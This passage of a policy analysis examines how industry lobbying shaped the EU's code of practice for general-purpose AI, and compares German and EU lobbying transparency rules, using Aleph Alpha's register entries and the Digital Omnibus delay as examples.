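The final text of 10 July is a compromise. Its fixed list has four systemic risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The list omits discrimination, but an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes fundamental rights among broader types of risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must use these types to list potential risks from their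 model. A company therefore can't skip fundamental rights, although it still makes the first judgement on whether a particular danger is systemic.

On the day the code was published, the German digital association Bitkom (2025) complained that the duty to search for risks had become stricter and that the code defined fundamental-rights risks ambiguously. Bitkom had no reason to exaggerate civil society's gains, so its complaint suggests that the drafters moved towards their critics' position after April.

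### Other changes up to July

Google and Microsoft did not prevail on everything else, and on some points the code became stricter with each draft.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | AI Office named as a possible evaluator | Provider chooses the assessor and may reject one who won't protect trade secrets | Required, with two exemptions |
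| Publication of safety frameworks and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess and mitigate risks | Summaries only, on the same condition |
| Records of serious incidents | Keep for 12 months | Keep for 36 months | Keep for at least five years |

The final code kept the provision on outside evaluation, which Google and eco had attacked most directly. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can do without independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

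The code's publication requirements, by contrast, became weaker. In the third draft, the experts acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry, but they dropped the general duty to publish in order to align the code more closely with the Act. The requirements in the July text are lower than what many companies were already doing.

The copyright chapter also changed in the industry's favour. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other parties' datasets had shrunk in the third draft to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". After the final version was published, Bitkom welcomed the fact that providers were in principle exempt from responsibility when they used such data. The investigation is less convincing when it says that a ban on infringing uses of a model had turned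 into reasonable efforts to prevent infringing output. eco's paper on the same draft objects to both a duty to make reasonable efforts and a duty to prohibit infringing uses, so the ban had apparently survived.

The code may even require less than the Act on energy reporting. On 19 February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after an MEP complained about this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026), the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the code allegedly allows exceptions. Google and eco had objected to the energy requirements in the drafts.

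### Who signed, and what signing means

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, Euronews reported. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Google signed even though the code still contained the outside evaluations the company had opposed. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

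Aleph Alpha announced its signature on 29 July, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Earlier that month it had planned to sign without the chapter on systemic risk. The Commission lists the company without a restriction like the one it notes for xAI, but this makes little practical difference as long as Aleph Alpha offers no model that counts as a systemic risk.

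The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026, not counting xAI, and 21 in September. Eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer on the list, and AI Studio Delta had been added. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large US signatories remained.

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It punishes breaches of the Act, not of the code, so Meta faces the same legal duties as Google and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration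 accused the Commission of using the code to force American companies to sign.

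## Transparency demands and their results, 2024 to 2026

Much of what LobbyControl reported about Aleph Alpha and the code of practice came from released documents and insiders. In spring 2024 it published two reports on rules that would routinely make such information public. Eschmann and Lange covered Berlin, while *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024) covered Brussels. By then Germany had considerably tightened its rules for lobbyists, but its ministers still did not have to publish whom they met.

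The table lists the demands that matter most for the AI Act. The last column gives the position in spring 2024 unless a later date is shown.

| Demand | Gap it would close | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| German ministers and state secretaries publish all meetings with lobbyists | Meetings come to light only when someone asks | No |
| German ministries publish every written submission on a planned law | They publish only papers from formal consultations, and only if the author agrees | Partly: lobbyists must upload their main papers themselves |
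| German register covers contacts with all ministry staff | Contacts below heads of unit do not count | No |
| Three-year wait before ministers and commissioners may lobby | Limits of 18 months in Berlin and two years for most commissioners | No |
| Governments publish their positions in the Council | Voters cannot see what their government argues for | No |
| EU institutions publish negotiating documents during the trilogue | Well-connected lobbyists see them first | No |
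| Commission officials down to heads of unit publish their meetings | Only the top level had to | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Binding EU register with fines | Lobbyists can stay off it or give false figures without a fine | No |
| Independent authority to enforce EU lobbying rules | Each institution polices itself | No: a new ethics body cannot investigate or punish |

LobbyControl also wants politicians to hear a balanced range of interests, but the EU report's list contains no specific rule for this. Commissioners have had instructions since 2019 to seek "a certain balance" in their meetings, but according to Katzemich and colleagues, 78 percent of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's meetings were with business. LobbyControl expects disclosure to help most, because a minister who has to publish a list of meetings may try to keep it from being one-sided.

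### What Berlin changed in 2024

LobbyControl's main demand on the German government is a "lobby footprint" (*Lobby-Fußspur*), a public record of who tried to influence each law. It would include letters and papers as well as meetings, and ministries would have to identify any passage they had copied from outsiders. Ministers would publish their meetings with lobbyists even when no law was under discussion. Under such a rule, the government itself would have had to disclose Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings.

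The cabinet adopted a weaker version on 6 March 2024. Since June 2024, a ministry has had to explain in the notes to a bill how far lobbyists contributed "significantly" to its content. Eschmann and Lange objected that officials decide for themselves what is significant, and that the notes don't cover unsuccessful lobbying. The rule would also have revealed little about the AI Act negotiations, because the government was taking a position on an EU law, not drafting its own bill.

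A reform of the federal forest law suggests that ministries could record every contact without too much work. When the MP Bernd Riexinger asked about meetings on the reform, the government identified 24 in less than a week. Sixteen were with the forestry industry and four with environmental groups. A disclosure rule would still need a clear definition of an official meeting. LobbyControl criticised economics minister Katherina Reiche for withholding information about her appearance at a lobbying summit called Moving MountAIns, which she described as private.

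The rules for lobbyists changed more. Since 1 March 2024, lobbyists have had to name the laws they want to influence, including EU laws on which they lobby the German government. They must also upload papers containing their main arguments and disclose any political office they held in the previous five years. Agencies must state how much each client pays them and which subcontractors they use. Lobbyists can no longer refuse to declare their spending, as 508 still did in January 2024.

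The governing parties had promised to include contacts with the desk officers who write most draft laws, but the reform covered only contacts with heads of unit and above. Employers' associations, trade unions and churches still did not have to register. The maximum fine was €50,000, which LobbyControl considered too low.

### Aleph Alpha's register entries

Three versions of Aleph Alpha's entry show what the reform achieved. The first dates from August 2023, during the AI Act negotiations, and the other two from after the reform.

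| | August 2023 | March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on lobbying | Not stated | €30,001 to €40,000 (for 2023) | €50,001 to €60,000 (for 2025) |
| Lobbying staff | 51 to 60 people | 0.35 full-time posts (for 2023) | 0.50 full-time posts (for 2025) |
| Laws and policies | EU AI Act and German AI strategy; start-up funding | German law implementing the AI Act | The same law; application of the AI Act; copyright; data protection |
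| Position papers | None | None | None |
| Individual meetings | None | None | None |

Aleph Alpha's first entry in the Lobbyregister is hardly usable. It lists five lobbyists but gives the number of lobbying staff as 51 to 60, which was probably the whole workforce. Eschmann and Lange found that other organisations had made the same mistake. The company also gave no spending figure, stating that it had not yet completed a financial year, although it had existed since 2019 and the same entry confirms that it had annual accounts.

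The figures in the March 2025 version are more plausible. They show 0.35 of a full-time post, less than two working days a week, shared among five people, including Jonas Andrulis. Aleph Alpha's declared spending for 2023 was only about one percent of the €3.05 million or more that Microsoft's German subsidiary had declared for the year to June 2022. Yet the company met the chancellor and several ministers in 2023, which was far more access than its budget would suggest.

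Aleph Alpha also reported its 2024 spending late. Lobbyists must update their spending figures within six months of the end of their financial year, so the company's were due by the end of June 2025. According to the Lobbyregister, the version with the 2023 figures remained current until 22 December 2025.

The new duty to name specific laws is more useful. In 2023 the company had written only "EU AI Act" and "related topics". By March 2025 it had disclosed that it wanted a German implementing law with little bureaucracy, the same application of the Act in every member state, and clarity about which authorities would supervise companies. It also wanted the government to follow the Commission's work on guidelines for the Act.

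The 2026 version in the Lobbyregister adds three more projects. Under data protection, Aleph Alpha repeats its text on the AI Act word for word, so its aims for data protection law remain unclear. In both later versions, the company states that it also lobbies through third parties but does not name them. To identify them, a reader would have to search for agencies that list Aleph Alpha as a client.

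According to both, the company also sometimes sends officials written statements on specific laws, but neither contains one. Perhaps it argued mostly in conversation, or did not consider any paper important enough to fall under the disclosure duty. Google's German entry, which is subject to the same rules, is far more informative and includes six papers on the code of practice. Aleph Alpha's entry also lacks the lobby papers on foundation models that LobbyControl obtained, because they predate the reform.

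### Secrecy in the Council

The German register matters for EU laws because the EU's own register largely misses lobbying in national capitals. It covers a government's representatives in Brussels only while their country holds the Council presidency, about once every 14 years. Yet four member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population can block most laws. Germany, France and Italy would have needed only one more country to stop the AI Act, so persuading the German government was a large step toward blocking it.

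Katzemich and colleagues therefore want governments to publish the positions they take into Council negotiations. They also want the EU institutions to release the trilogue's "four-column documents" during the talks. These tables show the three institutions' versions of a text alongside the compromise reached so far. The Council has argued that revealing governments' positions would seriously impair its decision-making. The argument has some merit, since governments find it harder to compromise once they have committed themselves in public. But EU judges have ruled several times that citizens must have access to such documents during the negotiations, even if they reveal governments' positions.

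A request for documents can take six weeks, by which time the negotiators may have moved on. In 2023 the EU Ombudsman found maladministration after the Parliament did not release documents on the Digital Markets Act until the trilogue was over. She suggested publishing such documents without waiting for a request, but could not compel the institutions to do so. The former MEP Sven Giegold, who took part in more than 100 trilogues, said well-funded lobbyists too often had trilogue papers before MEPs did. Such early access would fit the good timing of Microsoft's October 2023 paper on the most capable models, although there are other possible explanations.

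Germany's ambassador to the EU and his deputy have voluntarily published their meetings with lobbyists since late 2019, though not the topics. By February 2024, companies and business associations accounted for 83 percent of the 113 meetings, and none was with an environmental group. The other 290 or so staff published nothing. The figures support LobbyControl's complaint about unequal access in general, but the EU report's statement that Aleph Alpha and Mistral "pushed through" weak rules for their business goes further than the evidence on the AI Act allows.

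### Moves between politics and lobbying

German ministers and parliamentary state secretaries must report new jobs for 18 months after leaving office. The government can then impose a waiting period on the advice of a three-member panel. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the panel considered 34 jobs and recommended a wait in six cases, never for longer than a year. Eschmann and Lange argue that contacts and inside knowledge are still valuable after such a short wait. The AI Act supports their point, since almost three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's final vote.

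LobbyControl wants a three-year ban on lobbying jobs for former politicians and penalties for breaking the rules, which currently carry none. It does not want to bar them from business altogether, because many hold office for only one term. Germany has so far tightened the rules only for senior officials, who since April 2024 have had to report all new jobs for at least five years.

The Commission president already has a three-year cooling-off period after leaving office, and LobbyControl wants the same for all commissioners. The economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found in 2020 that a third of former commissioners had taken a position at a listed company. Neither the German nor the EU cooling-off rules would have applied to Cédric O, Mistral's lobbyist, because he had served in the French government.

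### What the €151 million covers

In October 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published an analysis of the EU Transparency Register. Technology companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, 33.6 percent more than in 2023 and, according to LobbyControl, a record. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament.

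Because organisations declare their spending in ranges, the analysis uses the lower end of each. An association that declares €100,000 to €199,999 adds €100,000 to the total. If the declarations are honest, the industry spends more than €151 million. The growth rate is less certain. A company that raises its spending from €199,000 to €201,000 moves up a range and appears to have doubled its spending, and a company that registers for the first time raises the total even if it has been lobbying for years. Neither effect is likely to account for an increase of a third, but both are reasons not to rely on the decimal place in the growth rate.

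The total covers everything the industry lobbies on in Brussels, including competition, online platforms and data protection. The register doesn't break spending down by law, so nobody can tell how much went on the AI Act. The register also leaves out lobbying of national governments.

Katzemich and colleagues counted 120 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 93 were with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society. These counts are evidently the basis for the 78 percent figure that LobbyControl and its partners reported in March 2024. The same report puts the EU lobbying budgets of the ten largest digital companies at more than €42 million a year, compared with €12 million for the ten largest carmakers.

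### The Digital Omnibus and the German implementing law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. LobbyControl wrote in its 2025/2026 annual report that the Commission's central proposals to weaken data protection and AI rules matched Big Tech's demands on many points. It also blamed pressure from the US government, which was using tariffs to resist limits on its technology companies.

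The changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay affects systems such as recruitment software, not the general-purpose models at the centre of the earlier disputes. The changes also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning apps that generate fake nude images of people.

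The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Companies also point to the cost, as Andrulis did in 2023. In its 2026 register entry, Aleph Alpha asks for the Act to be applied in a practical, unbureaucratic way that protects the interests of providers based in Germany. But LobbyControl argues that weak rules would make Europe more dependent on Google, Meta and Microsoft.

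The missing standards are a good reason to postpone a duty, but not to weaken it permanently. The argument about dependence is harder to settle, because a delay spares Google costs as well as small European developers. Businesses that buy AI systems from either would have to wait longer for the documentation and testing that the Act requires.

LobbyControl also holds the German government responsible. It accuses Chancellor Friedrich Merz of driving the removal of protective standards in Brussels, and says that Berlin's proposals for wider commercial use of private data draw on Big Tech's main lobbying messages. In March 2026, LobbyControl and the campaign group Campact compared a leaked draft of Germany's energy efficiency law with lobby papers. The comparison supports the annual report's description of "striking parallels" with the demands of large technology companies, but not its claim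 elsewhere that the research proves Reiche's ministry adopted their demands on data centres.

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but the country needs its own law to determine which authorities supervise companies. Aleph Alpha and Mistral have both registered as lobbying for an unbureaucratic version of this law. That could mean short forms and a single point of contact, which would be compatible with LobbyControl's call for consistent enforcement of European technology rules, or it could mean few inspections, which would conflict with it. Aleph Alpha's entry doesn't specify which. Because this is a German bill, the footprint rule requires the responsible ministry to disclose any contribution from lobbyists that it considers significant.
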